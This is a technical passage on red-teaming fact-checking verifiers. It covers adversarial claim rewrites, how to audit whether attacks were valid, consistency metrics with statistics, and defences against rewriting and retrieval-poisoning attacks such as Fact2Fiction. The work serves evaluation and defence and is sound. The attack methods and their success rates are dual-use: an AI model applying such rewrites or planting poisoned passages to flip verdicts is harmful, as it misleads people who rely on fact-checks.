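| Rewording, Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 40.53% | 32.00% | 28.53% | 4.80% |
| Rewording, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 17.07% | 16.80% | 12.53% | 2.40% |
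| Complex rewriting, Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |
| Complex rewriting, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 56.19% | 51.66% |

The fall from 78.40% to 0.27% means that only one of 294 changed verdicts passed the preservation test. Omission rewrites are almost bound to fail this test, so the result is the most dramatic but not the most informative. Ordinary rewording should preserve the claim, yet 55 of GPT-4.1's 64 successful attacks on Gemma-7B failed the test. AtomEval rejected only about 6% of valid rewrites in the annotators' sample, so its errors probably explain few of these failures.

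Neither filter is a good substitute for the preservation test. The similarity filter removed almost none of GPT-4.1's successful omissions, and the fluency filter removed almost none of Mistral's complex rewrites.

The preservation test also reverses the ranking of Mistral and GPT-4.1 against BERT. Mistral's complex rewrites changed 298 verdicts and GPT-4.1's changed 189, but AtomEval accepted only 50 of Mistral's as valid, compared with 171 of GPT-4.1's. Mistral's remaining success rate of 15.11% may still be too high, because AtomEval also accepted about 18% of the invalid rewrites in the annotators' sample. At that rate, it would accept about 54 of Mistral's 298 even if none were valid. Errors at that rate could not explain the 171 it accepted from GPT-4.1.

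A rewrite that fails the test can still expose an error. GPT-4.1 also broadened the desk claim to "a piece of furniture", which AtomEval rejects because the claim no longer specifies a desk. The evidence still refutes the broader claim, so a verifier that supported it would be wrong. But a verifier can refute "a desk" and support "a piece of furniture" without contradicting itself, since the thing could be a chair. VASR is therefore better suited to counting contradictions than to counting all wrong verdicts.

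Cen and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to repair 40 rewrites that had changed the verifier's verdict but also changed the claim's meaning, 20 each for BERT and Gemma-7B. GPT-4.1 restored the missing or changed details while keeping as much of the new wording as possible. All 40 repaired rewrites passed the preservation test, but only 9 still changed the verdict, 7 with BERT and 2 with Gemma-7B. For the other 31, the changed meaning was probably the main reason the verdict had changed, although the repairs may also have removed wording that contributed to the error.

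These results come from general claims with fixed evidence, so they do not show how many attacks on a scientific verifier would pass the same test. AtomEval's entailment model was trained on FEVER, which may make it less accurate on biomedical claims. A tester would need to compare the model's output with expert labels on such claims before relying on AtomEval's VASR.

### Checking during the search

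A check after the attack can remove invalid successes, but it can't recover the valid ones that the search might have found if it had continued. DECEIVE-AFC, the attack by Ou and colleagues, therefore has a semantic guard that tests each rewrite during the search. The guard requires an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 and two-way entailment. If a rewrite fails, the attack tries another change.

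The final evaluation is less strict. It accepts a similarity of 0.7 and requires only that the entailment model detects no contradiction. Rewrites that weaken a claim or add to it could meet that condition, so people check every case that meets only the looser standard.

The table compares the attack with and without the guard, under the same final evaluation.

| Version | Verdicts changed | Valid successes | Share of changes that were valid |
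|---|---|---|---|
| With the guard | 42.1% | 36.6% | 87% |
| Without the guard | 43.3% | 23.1% | 53% |

Removing the guard reduced the attack's valid successes by more than a third. The guard and the final evaluation use the same kinds of measure, so some of the guard's benefit may come from selecting rewrites that score well on those measures.

### The audit of 54 paraphrases

Islam and colleagues reviewed 54 paraphrases themselves and rejected 12 (22%). Seven added information contrary to the original claim, four changed its meaning in other ways, and one was nonsensical. Of the 42 they accepted, they rated 28 as high quality, 13 as medium and one as low.

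They did not sample the other five kinds of alteration. They also do not report blinding the reviewers, who may therefore have known that every rewrite had changed the verdict.

As an illustration, suppose that 42 of every 54 successes were valid across all six alterations. The attack success rates on SciFact would become:

retrieval-augmented verifier: 77.18% × 42/54 = 60.0%

MultiVerS: 67.65% × 42/54 = 52.6%

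Even if the 54 were a random sample, the estimate for the retrieval-augmented verifier would still range from roughly 50% to 67% because the sample is small. The assumption that the other alterations are equally reliable is probably generous, given the errors in the published examples of unions and negations. However, the search stopped at the first changed verdict. If it had used a check like the one in DECEIVE-AFC and continued after an alteration failed, it might have found a valid attack on some of the same claims.

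### An audit procedure

The following procedure adapts these methods to a test with several kinds of alteration.

1. **Set the standard first.** For each alteration, write down the entailment it requires and what each verdict means. Do this before anyone sees which attacks succeeded.
2. **Sample every type of alteration.** Choose successes at random within each type, and review all of them where there are few. In the tests by Islam and colleagues, vague wording alone changed only four MultiVerS verdicts on SciFact. If reviewers find no invalid rewrites among 30, up to about 10% of that type could still be invalid.
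3. **Blind the reviewers.** Hide the verifier's verdicts and the name of the attack. Mix in rewrites that did not change the verdict, along with some that the tester has deliberately made invalid. The invalid ones show whether reviewers notice a reversed effect or a missing condition.
4. **Have two subject experts judge each case separately.** Show them the altered claim and the evidence, and ask which verdict is correct. Then show them the original and ask whether the required entailment holds. The first answer identifies wrong verdicts, and the second identifies contradictions. Do not ask how similar the claims are.
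5. **Require a written reason for every rejection.** "Changed meaning" is too general to act on. "Adds a causal link" or "drops the patient group" tells the tester which instruction or rule to correct. Record how often the experts agreed before they discussed their differences.
6. **Correct the success rate by type.** Multiply the number of changed verdicts of each type by the share that reviewers accepted, add the results, and divide by the number of initially correct verdicts.

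Suppose a verifier judged 170 claims correctly, and an attack then changed 94 of those verdicts, 70 with paraphrases and 24 with negations. The raw success rate is 94 ÷ 170, or 55%. If reviewers accept 80% of the sampled paraphrases and 50% of the sampled negations, an estimated 56 + 12 = 68 successes are valid, and the corrected rate is 40%. Applying the 80% acceptance rate for paraphrases to both types would give 44%.

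## Measuring logical consistency

Even an audited attack success rate leaves out contradictions that begin with a wrong verdict, and it requires labelled claims. Consistency measures count how often verdicts break the consistency rules, so they also work on unlabelled claims. But published measures divide the count by different totals, so the same verdicts can score well on one and badly on another.

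The ten invented claims below show the differences. The evidence is a trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure in women and had no effect in men. The trial did not record strokes. The last column gives the verifier's probability that the claim is true. The verifier returns "supported" at 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below.

| | Claim | Correct verdict | Verifier's verdict | Probability |
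|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drug lowered blood pressure in women | supported | supported | 0.90 |
| 2 | The drug reduced women's blood pressure | supported | not enough information | 0.60 |
| 3 | The drug did not lower blood pressure in women | refuted | refuted | 0.15 |
| 4 | The drug changed blood pressure in women | supported | supported | 0.85 |
| 5 | The drug lowered blood pressure in men | refuted | supported | 0.80 |
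| 6 | The drug did not lower blood pressure in men | supported | refuted | 0.20 |
| 7 | The drug lowered blood pressure in women and in men | refuted | refuted | 0.10 |
| 8 | The drug lowered blood pressure in women, in men or in both | supported | not enough information | 0.60 |
| 9 | The drug prevented strokes in women | not enough information | not enough information | 0.50 |
| 10 | The drug did not prevent strokes in women | not enough information | not enough information | 0.45 |

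The verifier is right about six of the ten. Consistency rules connect nine pairs:

- Claims 1 and 2 are equivalent.
- Claims 1 and 3, 5 and 6, and 9 and 10 are negations of each other.
- Claim 1 entails 4 and 8, claim 5 entails 8, and claim 7 entails 1 and 5.

### Counting pairs and groups

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, defined two violation rates for entailment models. For pairs of claims they become:

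global violation rate = related pairs that break a rule ÷ all related pairs

conditional violation rate = related pairs that break a rule ÷ related pairs to which a rule applies

If A entails B, a rule applies when the verifier supports A, which requires it to support B, or when it refutes B, which requires it to refute A. For equivalent claims and negations, a rule applies when the verifier supports or refutes at least one of the two claims.

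In the example, three of the nine pairs break a rule: 1 and 2, 1 and 8, and 5 and 8. The global rate is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. No rule applies to three other pairs, because refuting claim 7 leaves claims 1 and 5 open, and the verifier left both 9 and 10 undecided. The conditional rate excludes those three pairs, so it is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

Checking claims only in pairs misses a contradiction among three of them. The verifier supports claims 1 and 5 but refutes claim 7, which joins them with "and". Counting this three-claim test as a tenth check raises the two rates to 4 ÷ 10 and 4 ÷ 7.

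The gap between the global and conditional violation rates can be large. Li and colleagues tested whether BERT, a small language model trained on the SNLI dataset, followed the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. The global rate was 18.6% and the conditional rate was 60.3%, so the rule applied to only about 31% of the pairs. With only 5% of the training data, the rates were 26.3% and 64.4%, and the rule applied to about 41% of the pairs. Most of the improvement in the global rate with more training data therefore came from the model predicting fewer contradictions.

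A third measure treats all the claims in a group as one unit:

violation-free share = claim groups without a violation ÷ all claim groups

The example has four groups: women (claims 1 to 4), men (5 and 6), compounds with their parts (1, 5, 7 and 8), and strokes (9 and 10). The men and stroke groups have no violations, so the share is 50%.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses a stricter version called family consistency, which requires every answer in a group to be correct. Only the stroke group passes, because the verdicts on claims 5 and 6 are consistent with each other but both wrong. The name is misleading, since a group can fail without any contradiction among its answers.

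Gu and Chen wrote 350 families of questions, each consisting of a short logic question and four rewrites of it. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy on the originals and got all five versions right in 86.6% of families. o4-mini answered 98.6% of the originals correctly and got all five versions right in 96.9% of families.

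GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the rewrite right 98.7% of the time when the rewrite changed a sentence to the passive voice. The figure fell to 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A higher reasoning setting raised the model's family consistency to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with the same setting because gains on nested negations offset losses on questions about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, up from 5. The questions follow templates and need no search, so the percentages are not estimates for scientific verifiers.

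### Probabilities

A verifier that reports probabilities can break a rule by a little or a lot. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list rules that include the following, where P is the probability that a claim is true:

if A entails B: P(A) ≤ P(B)

if A and B are equivalent: P(A) = P(B)

negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1

"and": max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

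"or": max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

In the example, six of the nine pairs violate a rule, but three of them do so by only 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the only remaining violations are the three pairs already found inconsistent from the verdicts. The average violation over all nine pairs is 0.11. The largest again involves three claims. The "and" rule requires claim 7 to be between 0.70 and 0.80, but the verifier gave it 0.10.

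These rules apply to the probability that the claim is true, not to the verifier's confidence in its verdict. A verifier that is 95% confident in "refuted" assigns the claim a very low probability of being true. If the verifier gives a separate probability for each of the three verdicts, the "supported" probabilities of a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1, because some probability goes to "not enough information". In that case, the tester should instead check that negating the claim swaps the probabilities of "supported" and "refuted".

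A fixed tolerance treats all misses of the same size alike. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the probabilities as betting prices and calculate the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q sum to 1. The sum is off by 0.05 for both claims 1 and 3 and claims 9 and 10, but V is 0.006 for the first pair and 0.003 for the second, because the same error gives a larger V when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V is at least 0.01, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation, so neither pair is a violation. For equivalent claims, q is 1 minus the second claim's probability. Claims 1 and 2 have a V of 0.13, which is a violation.

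On questions from prediction websites, o1-mini broke the negation rule 58% of the time, the paraphrase rule 56% and the entailment rule 27%. The entailment rule is an inequality, which is easier to satisfy than the equations in the other two rules, and even two random probabilities would satisfy it half the time. The lower figure therefore does not show that the model was better at entailment.

### Facts joined by "not", "and" and "or"

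Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, applied consistency rules to facts from knowledge graphs. Each simple fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vietnam, capital, Hanoi". Their program searches the graph outward from the subject and gives the model about 1,000 tokens of related facts. The model then answers yes or no to whether the fact is correct. Its answers are consistent if:

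answer(not p) = not answer(p)

answer(p and q) = answer(p) and answer(q)

answer(p or q) = answer(p) or answer(q)

Every longer combination of simple facts can be rewritten as "and" statements joined by "or", so the model's answers to the simple facts determine the consistent answer to the whole. For logical laws, the model must give the same answer to two equivalent forms, such as "p and q" and "q and p". The score is the share of cases in which the answers match as required.

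Ghosh and colleagues built three benchmarks from knowledge graphs: FreebaseLFC (592,213 facts), NELLLFC (142,804 facts) and WikiLFC (about 601 million facts). The test sets contain 5,000 examples of each type, but WikiLFC has only simple facts and their negations. The table shows accuracy, then consistency, on FreebaseLFC before any extra training. The GPT-4o test used about 1,000 queries per type.

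| Model | "Not" | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.91 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.32 / 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

Larger models, such as Llama2-70B, were not always more consistent than smaller ones. GPT-4o was less consistent on facts that combined "and" with "or", scoring 0.87 on "p or (q and r)" and 0.81 on "p and (q or r)". Fine-tuning raised the average consistency of the three smallest models across the benchmarks from 0.74 to 0.88.

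The "not" column adds little to accuracy for the four open-weight models. With yes-or-no answers, a model contradicts itself on a fact and its negation when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If it is never wrong on both, then:

consistency = 2 × accuracy − 1

The formula gives 0.80 for Llama2-13B, and the measured score is 0.81. The other three Llama2 and Gemma scores are also within 0.02 of the formula's values. GPT-4o differs, because its two scores are both 0.91, which implies that it was wrong about both statements in 4.5% of pairs.

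Its scores also depend on an unusual definition of negation. To negate a fact, the program replaces the object with one that makes the statement false. In one example, the original statement is that the Golden Globe for Best Director honoured the film *Born on the Fourth of July*, and the negation is that it honoured *Chamada a Cobrar*. The award has honoured many films, so accepting both statements is an error but not a logical contradiction. The score therefore measures whether a model can tell a true statement from a false one.

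To test consistency on text, Ghosh and colleagues wrote negations by hand for 580 supported and 220 refuted claims from FEVER. Gemma-2B had an accuracy of 0.73 and a consistency of 0.95, which implies that it was wrong about both the claim and its negation in nearly a quarter of the pairs. A model that accepted every original claim and rejected every negation would have an accuracy of about 0.725 and perfect consistency. Gemma's high consistency could therefore come largely from reacting to the word "not".

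### Clinical-trial statements

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition that scored verifiers on two kinds of edits to a statement: those that should keep its verdict and those that should change it. The competition used NLI4CT, a benchmark in which each statement either follows from a breast cancer trial report or contradicts it, and added 5,000 edited versions of the 500 test statements. For example, "lasts a total of 14 days" became "lasts 2 weeks", which should keep the verdict, and "lasts a total of 3 hours", which should change it.

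consistency = meaning-preserving edits with the same verdict as the original ÷ all meaning-preserving edits

faithfulness = meaning-changing edits that change the verdict ÷ meaning-changing edits of correctly judged originals

Faithfulness counts only edits that reverse the correct verdict. Consistency does not depend on whether the original verdict was right. A verifier that always gives the same verdict has perfect consistency and zero faithfulness, and one that guesses at random scores about 50% on both.

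The table shows six of the 25 systems. F1 covers only the original statements.

| Team and model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| NYCU-NLP, SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| YNU-HPCC, DeBERTa | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| iML, SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Concordia University, BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

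The 25 systems averaged 0.72 for faithfulness and 0.67 for consistency. Concordia's F1 does not reflect how badly the system failed on edited statements. Its faithfulness and consistency scores would make sense if it labeled nearly every edited statement as following from the report.

Even good consistency scores are modest. A system that judged 80% of original and edited statements correctly, and made its errors independently, would be consistent 68% of the time. FZI-WIM's score was only five points higher. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) reports that using a majority vote across several chains of reasoning raised consistency by 0.75 points over a single chain.

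Two kinds of edit do not fit a verifier with three verdicts. The first adds a medical definition to the statement and accounts for 1,500 of the 3,224 meaning-preserving edits. Jullien and colleagues treat the definitions as true, but the trial report does not contain them, so under the rule for "and", the correct verdict on a previously supported statement would become "not enough information". The second kind rewrites a statement to contradict the original, and Jullien and colleagues always label the result a contradiction of the report. That label is reliable only if the original was true. "Lasts 14 days" contradicts the false statement "lasts 30 days", but it could match the report.

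Edits involving numbers also count for little in the totals. Only 500 of the 5,000 edits change or rephrase a number, although *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) counts 148 test statements that require comparing quantities and 95 that require calculating them. Scoring each type of edit separately would show a weakness with numbers that the overall score can hide.

### Consistent but wrong

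The next table applies every count-based measure to the ten claims. It compares the example verifier with a perfect one and with two that each give every claim the same verdict. For the measures of Ghosh and colleagues and of Jullien and colleagues, "supported" counts as yes and the other verdicts as no. Claims 2 to 4 are edits of claim 1, and claim 6 is an edit of claim 5.

| Measure | Example verifier | Perfect verifier | Always "not enough information" | Always "supported" |
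|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6/10 | 10/10 | 2/10 | 5/10 |
| Global violation rate | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 3/9 |
| Conditional violation rate | 3/6 | 0/6 | no rule applies | 3/9 |
| Violation-free groups | 2/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| Groups with every verdict right | 1/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Ghosh and colleagues' consistency | 2/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Jullien and colleagues' consistency | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
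| Jullien and colleagues' faithfulness | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/1 | 0/1 |

A verifier that always answers "not enough information" has no violations, and both constant verifiers are perfectly consistent on meaning-preserving edits. The perfect verifier loses a point on the yes-or-no measure because it correctly leaves claims 9 and 10 undecided, and the measure counts that as answering "no" to both a claim and its negation. The three-verdict negation rule avoids this penalty.

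Probability scores have the same weakness. A verifier that gives every claim a probability of 50% satisfies all five probability rules listed above.

Real models come close to these extremes. Ghosh and colleagues tested Llama2-13B on one of De Morgan's laws, which says that "not (p or q)" means the same as "not p and not q". The model called everything true, so its consistency was 1.00 and its accuracy was 0.25. On NELLLFC, Llama2-7B gave the same answer to "p and q" as to "q and p" in 99% of cases, but its accuracy was 0.26.

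Newer models can also repeat the same mistake reliably. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave three models false claims that misrepresent real biomedical studies. With a detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same verdict in all three runs for every claim, but it labelled at most 44.58% of these false claims as incorrect.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) found a similar pattern on a small clinical test with only ten examples for each of its four tasks. Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.25 accuracy, but their repeated answers agreed 87% of the time. The models scored 0.918 on questions about the underlying medical facts, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain most of the errors.

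Consistency may still help estimate accuracy when correct answers are unavailable. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer consistency violations overall tended to be more accurate. But the link was unreliable for individual rules. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another.

### Disagreement by chance and repeated tries

Some contradictions need no attacker. If a verifier misjudges each of two equivalent claims with an independent 10% chance, and there are only two possible verdicts, it will disagree with itself whenever exactly one verdict is wrong:

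2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

With three possible verdicts, the disagreement rate can reach 19%, because two wrong verdicts may also differ. Real errors are rarely independent, since a difficult claim tends to stay difficult when reworded. The tester therefore has to measure the baseline by resubmitting unchanged claims.

Pavlíček and colleagues found that repeating the same request could produce a different verdict even with random sampling turned off. The variation decreased when one loaded copy of the model served all the requests. Caching on the server may have contributed, but they did not isolate the cause.

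The number of runs also affects the score. Ghafoor and colleagues count a claim as consistent only if all three runs give the same verdict. If each run had an independent 5% chance of differing from the usual verdict, about 86% of claims would count as consistent with three runs, but only about 60% with ten.

Group size has a similar effect on family consistency. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get every version right in 59% of five-version families and 35% of ten-version families, so scores for families of different sizes are not comparable.

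An attacker benefits from chance by trying repeatedly. If each valid rewrite has an independent chance p of changing a correct verdict, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, as in the first section's example, the chance that at least one rewrite makes the verdict wrong is 40% after 10 tries, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. For a verifier that starts with 170 correct verdicts, 20 random rewrites per claim would make about 109 of them wrong, close to the 115 that the genetic algorithm of Islam and colleagues changed on MultiVerS. Because the 5% is invented, this comparison does not show that their search was no better than chance, but it does show why the success rate alone is not enough to tell whether it was better.

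The average chance that a rewrite changes the verdict is not enough to predict how many claims an attack will succeed on. If half the claims had a 10% chance per rewrite and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but 20 rewrites per claim would succeed on only 44% of claims.

A random-rewrite baseline directly measures the effect of repeated tries. In this baseline, the same language model rewrites each claim under the same validity checks and query limit, but without seeing the verifier's output. If the attack succeeds more often than the baseline, that is evidence that its search strategy works.

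### When many pairs share one source claim

One difficult source claim can produce many violations. In the ten-claim example, one wrong verdict on claim 8 causes two of the three violations. Treating related pairs as independent therefore makes a result look more precise than it is.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for such groups. With n scores, a score sᵢ for each and a mean of s̄:

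SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every two different scores from the same source claim, in both orders. If all source claims have m rewrites and the correlation between their scores is r, this simplifies to approximately:

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose 100 source claims have ten rewrites each, and 20% of the 1,000 resulting pairs contain a violation. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. If pairs from the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the interval is ±5.8 points. If all ten rewrites of a claim always succeed or fail together, it is ±7.8 points, the same as for 100 independent pairs. The clinical-trial competition similarly averaged ten edits per original statement.

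Resampling is an alternative to the formula. The program *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the score each time. A tester can group each source claim with all its rewrites and repeated runs. Source claims that depend on the same abstract should form one group.

Comparisons between two verifiers should use the difference on each claim group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for paired scores:

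SE(difference) = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of groups)

The uncertainty in the difference between two verifiers' scores depends on how often they disagree on individual groups, which their totals don't show. Suppose verifier A has no violations in 80 of 100 groups and verifier B has none in 85. If B passes every group that A passes plus five more, the 95% interval for the five-point difference is about ±4.3 points. If B passes 15 groups that A fails but fails 10 that A passes, the interval is about ±9.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

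### What to report

Two consistency scores are comparable only if readers can tell what each test counted and how hard the tester searched for failures. A report should contain:

1. **The rules.** State what each verdict means, which way entailment runs for every type of alteration, and whether the verifier judged related claims on the same evidence set.
2. **The numbers behind the percentages.** Give the number of source claims, the number of rewrites per claim, the size of the groups, and how many pairs each rule applied to.
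3. **Accuracy.** Report it separately for original and altered claims and for each correct verdict, along with how often the verifier answered "not enough information".
4. **Violations by type.** Give the global and conditional rates for each rule, and the share of groups without a violation. Include alterations that should change the verdict, since a constant verifier fails those.
5. **Repeated runs.** State how often unchanged claims received different verdicts, how many runs there were, and how the tester combined them. Record the model version, settings and dates.
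6. **The search.** State the query limit and which outputs the attack used. Show the success rate at several limits beside the random-rewrite baseline.
7. **Validity.** Give the success rate before and after removing invalid rewrites.
8. **Uncertainty.** Calculate intervals by source claim, and use paired differences to compare verifiers.
9. **The data.** Publish the claims, verdicts and evidence sets where access rules and safety allow, so that others can calculate measures the report left out.

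## Making a verifier more consistent and testing the repair

A developer can repair a verifier at four points: when it reads the claim, during training, when it gathers evidence, and after it reaches its verdicts. The published repairs reduce errors but don't eliminate them. Some also lower accuracy on ordinary claims, as strict instructions did when Liu and colleagues tested them on compound claims.

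### Warning the verifier about altered claims

Islam and colleagues added a step called attack-reflection to their retrieval-augmented verifier. A language model first checks the claim for changes an attacker may have made. If it finds any, the verifier receives a description of them along with the claim and the abstracts. The step needs no training, but it adds at least one model call per claim.

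The table shows the results against their genetic algorithm.

| | SciFact, without | SciFact, with | HealthVer, without | HealthVer, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 79.26% | 76.06% | 71.98% | 70.33% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18.09% | 28.19% | 15.38% | 27.47% |
| Attack success rate | 77.18% | 62.94% | 78.63% | 60.94% |

After the repair, the verifier kept 53 correct verdicts under attack on SciFact, up from 34, and 50 on HealthVer, up from 28. On unaltered claims, it got six fewer right on SciFact and three fewer on HealthVer, differences small enough to be due to chance. Most attacks still succeeded, and on SciFact the repair only brought the verifier about level with MultiVerS, which kept 55 correct verdicts with no defence.

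The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because these success rates include rewrites that changed the claim's meaning. A verifier that detects signs of tampering may return the verdict it would give the original claim. If the rewrite changed the meaning, that verdict is wrong but still counts as resistance to the attack. The largest drop was for TextFooler on HealthVer, from 63.36% to 39.06%, and TextFooler's word swaps often change the meaning. Testing the verifier on alterations that should reverse the verdict would show how much of the improvement is real.

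The search queried the defended verifier, so its rewrites had to succeed despite the warning. But Islam and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about the reflection step and adapted to it, for example by discarding rewrites that triggered a warning. Llama 3.1 both wrote the altered claims and ran the verifier, which may have made the changes easier for the verifier to recognize. Islam and colleagues also give no false alarm rate for unaltered claims.

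### Training on altered claims

Adversarial training adds altered claims to the training data, each with the verdict that the consistency rules require. The examples can come from successful attacks or from the rules. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that generates them from the rules. It combines the facts that a tsunami makes wood moister and that moister wood weathers more into a new example, that a tsunami increases weathering. It also penalizes the model during training when its answers break a rule.

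Successful attacks need auditing before they are used as training data. Islam and colleagues rejected more than a fifth of the paraphrases they reviewed, and training on the rejected paraphrases with their original verdicts would teach a verifier the wrong answers. They did not retrain a verifier on the attacks they found, so the benefit for scientific claims remains unmeasured. Cheng and colleagues warn that improving one type of consistency does not necessarily improve others, so a verifier trained on paraphrases may still fail on unions.

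Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect of training three small models on yes-or-no facts from knowledge graphs. The training set had 1,000 examples each of simple facts, false versions of them, pairs of facts joined by "and", and pairs joined by "or". They trained the models to answer each example correctly, without rewarding consistency directly. This works in principle because a model that judges a compound fact and all its parts correctly must also be consistent.

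Average accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88, alongside the rise in consistency reported in the previous section. The models were trained only on examples from FreebaseLFC, but they also improved on the other two benchmarks. Individual results were less uniform.

| Model, benchmark and type of fact | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, FreebaseLFC, "p and q" | 0.39 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.86 |
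| Gemma-2B, NELLLFC, "p or q" | 0.75 → 0.88 | 0.98 → 0.87 |
| Llama2-13B, NELLLFC, "p and (q or r)" | 0.42 → 0.38 | 0.75 → 0.85 |
| Llama2-7B, NELLLFC, "p or q" | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.78 |

Gemma's loss of consistency in the second row is probably harmless. A model that accepts nearly everything is consistent on "or", and training seems to have stopped Gemma from doing that. The third row is more worrying because Llama2-13B became more consistent but less accurate, which a developer who tracked only consistency would have counted as progress.

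Ghosh and colleagues reduced training time by updating a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For Llama2-7B, each pass through the data took 4.43 hours, compared with 12.52 hours for full training, or about 89 hours instead of 250 over 20 passes. Adding a simple instruction to answer "yes" only if the fact appeared in the context took almost no time, but it slightly lowered Llama2-13B's accuracy and consistency. They found that instructions tended to be enough for Llama2-70B and GPT-4o.

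Before anyone applies the method to scientific claims, its training set needs to include claims that the evidence doesn't settle, along with their negations. Ghosh and colleagues labelled a fact true if it appeared in the supplied context and false otherwise. A scientific verifier trained this way would learn to refute claims that its evidence doesn't mention, when the correct verdict is "not enough information".

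### Giving related claims the same evidence

Training cannot repair a contradiction that comes from retrieval. The direct remedy is to judge related claims against the same evidence. In the general-knowledge tests described earlier, giving every paraphrase the same documents removed between a quarter and a half of the inconsistency.

A public verifier usually receives one wording at a time, so it has to find the related evidence itself. It can write several versions of the claim, search for each, remove duplicates and judge the original claim against the combined passages, arranged in a fixed order. If two searches return five passages each and share two, the verifier reads eight passages, 60% more than after one search. It could also save the evidence set and reuse it when someone submits an equivalent claim, but it would need to recognize the equivalence and update the set as new papers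 appear.

For the two vitamin D wordings, a combined evidence set would contain both the 51-country study and the deficiency study. The verifier could no longer refute one wording and support the other just because each search had found a different study. It would still need a rule for reporting conflicting evidence.

Sharing evidence can also spread an error. If every version of the search misses the same key paper, the verdicts will all agree but may all be wrong. A false passage that ranks highly for one version would also become part of the evidence for the others. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, argue that sound reasoning is of little use if the search systematically misses counter-evidence. They propose that a verifier declare which sources it searches, how, and up to what date, with a monitor to detect when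 it has skipped a qualifying document. A developer could check such a declaration for a fixed collection of abstracts, but nobody could check it for the open web.

### Filtering planted passages

He and colleagues tested Fact2Fiction, their poisoning attack, against three defences. The first paraphrases the claim before checking it, so the search may no longer find passages written for the original wording. The second divides the retrieved passages into two groups by vector similarity and removes tightly packed groups, because passages written for one attack tend to resemble each other. The third removes passages that a language model finds hard to predict, which can be a sign of unnatural text.

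The table gives the reversal rate, then the fail rate, with 1% of the collection poisoned. The fail rate counts both reversed verdicts and verdicts that became undecided.

| Verifier and attack | No defence | Paraphrasing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% / 47.6% | 34.2% / 47.6% | 10.0% / 35.3% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% / 55.8% | 39.4% / 56.1% | 26.0% / 47.2% |
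| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% / 53.6% | 35.4% / 54.7% | 13.9% / 29.6% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% / 65.3% | 39.4% / 59.9% | 26.6% / 47.5% |

Paraphrasing the claim did little, because the planted passages answer the verifier's narrower questions however the claim is worded. The predictability filter looked no more promising, because planted and genuine passages had largely overlapping scores.

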